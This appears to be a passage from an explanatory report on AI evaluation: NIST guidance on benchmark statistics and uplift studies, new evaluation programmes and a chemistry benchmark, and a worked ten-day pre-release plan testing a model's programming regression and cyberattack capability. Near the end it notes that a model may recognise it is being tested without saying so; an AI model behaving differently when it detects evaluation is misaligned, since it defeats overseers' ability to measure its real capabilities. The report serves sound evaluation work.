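NIST published a related report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, in February. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on a wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The usual standard error describes uncertainty about generalised accuracy.

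The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between questions and between AI models, to estimate the uncertainty. NIST demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and says they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Jamison notes that this precision depends on specifying the statistical model correctly.

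Two more NIST drafts cover other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organisation's objectives, and its comment period closed on 6 October. On 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February 2027. NIST's announcements of the benchmark and TEVV-Athlon drafts cite no evidence that following either draft helps evaluators predict real-world performance better.

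NIST also helps run and develop tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text, and will withhold the test data from them beforehand. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale AI's partnership with the NIST centre now called CAISSI.

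### Ten days before a release

Suppose an outside evaluator gets access to a new model ten days before its release. The developer wants to know whether the new model is worse at programming than the current version, and whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack without help. The final version of the new model will arrive on day 7.

| Day | What she runs or does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the plan and a draft report, then tries a few items | She decides how to treat cheating and failed runs before seeing results, and checks that the logs work |
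| 2 | Starts 20 long cyber tasks in an isolated network, with three attempts at each and the model's safeguards off | These take longest, and a success could stop the launch |
| 3 | Runs 1,000 public programming items on both versions | The comparison takes hours and can catch a small regression |
| 4 | Runs 200 new programming items on both versions | A large gap between old and new items would suggest inflation |
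| 5–6 | Reads the cyber transcripts, repeats broken runs and gives the most promising tasks better tools and a larger budget | The first attempts may understate what the model can do |
| 7–8 | Repeats all the programming items on the final version, along with the five cyber tasks on which the snapshot came closest to success | An improvement would probably show there first |
| 9 | Reads the new transcripts and checks a sample of the grading | A fault in the grader could change the result |
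| 10 | Completes the report and stores the run records | The developer has to decide |

The evaluator starts the cyber tasks first because they are slow, although the programming results will be ready sooner. If a cyber attempt succeeds, she tells the developer that day. If she falls behind, she should drop the new programming items before the tests of the final version, because a check with 200 items would miss a lot of score inflation, and inflation matters less when she is comparing two versions from the same developer.

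Suppose the final version passes 91.2% of the public programming items and the current version passes 90.1%, and on 6% of the items exactly one of them passes. The final version leads by 1.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points, so a decline of more than half a point is unlikely on items like these. The earlier snapshot failed all 20 cyber tasks, which is compatible with success on up to 14% of similar tasks. Counting all 60 attempts doesn't lower that limit much, because they cover only 20 different tasks.

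She also can't tell whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a test. The International Network notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Her report could say:

The final version shows no sign of being worse at programming than the current one. An earlier snapshot failed 20 simulated cyberattacks, with three attempts at each. The final version also failed the five that the snapshot came closest to completing.

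The evaluator does not know how the final version would do on the other 15 attacks, whether a team with more time or better tools would get further, or whether the model recognised the tests. Both programming scores may be inflated, and the check could easily have missed inflation of less than 5 points. The evaluator will run all 20 attacks on the final version and publish the results three weeks after the release.
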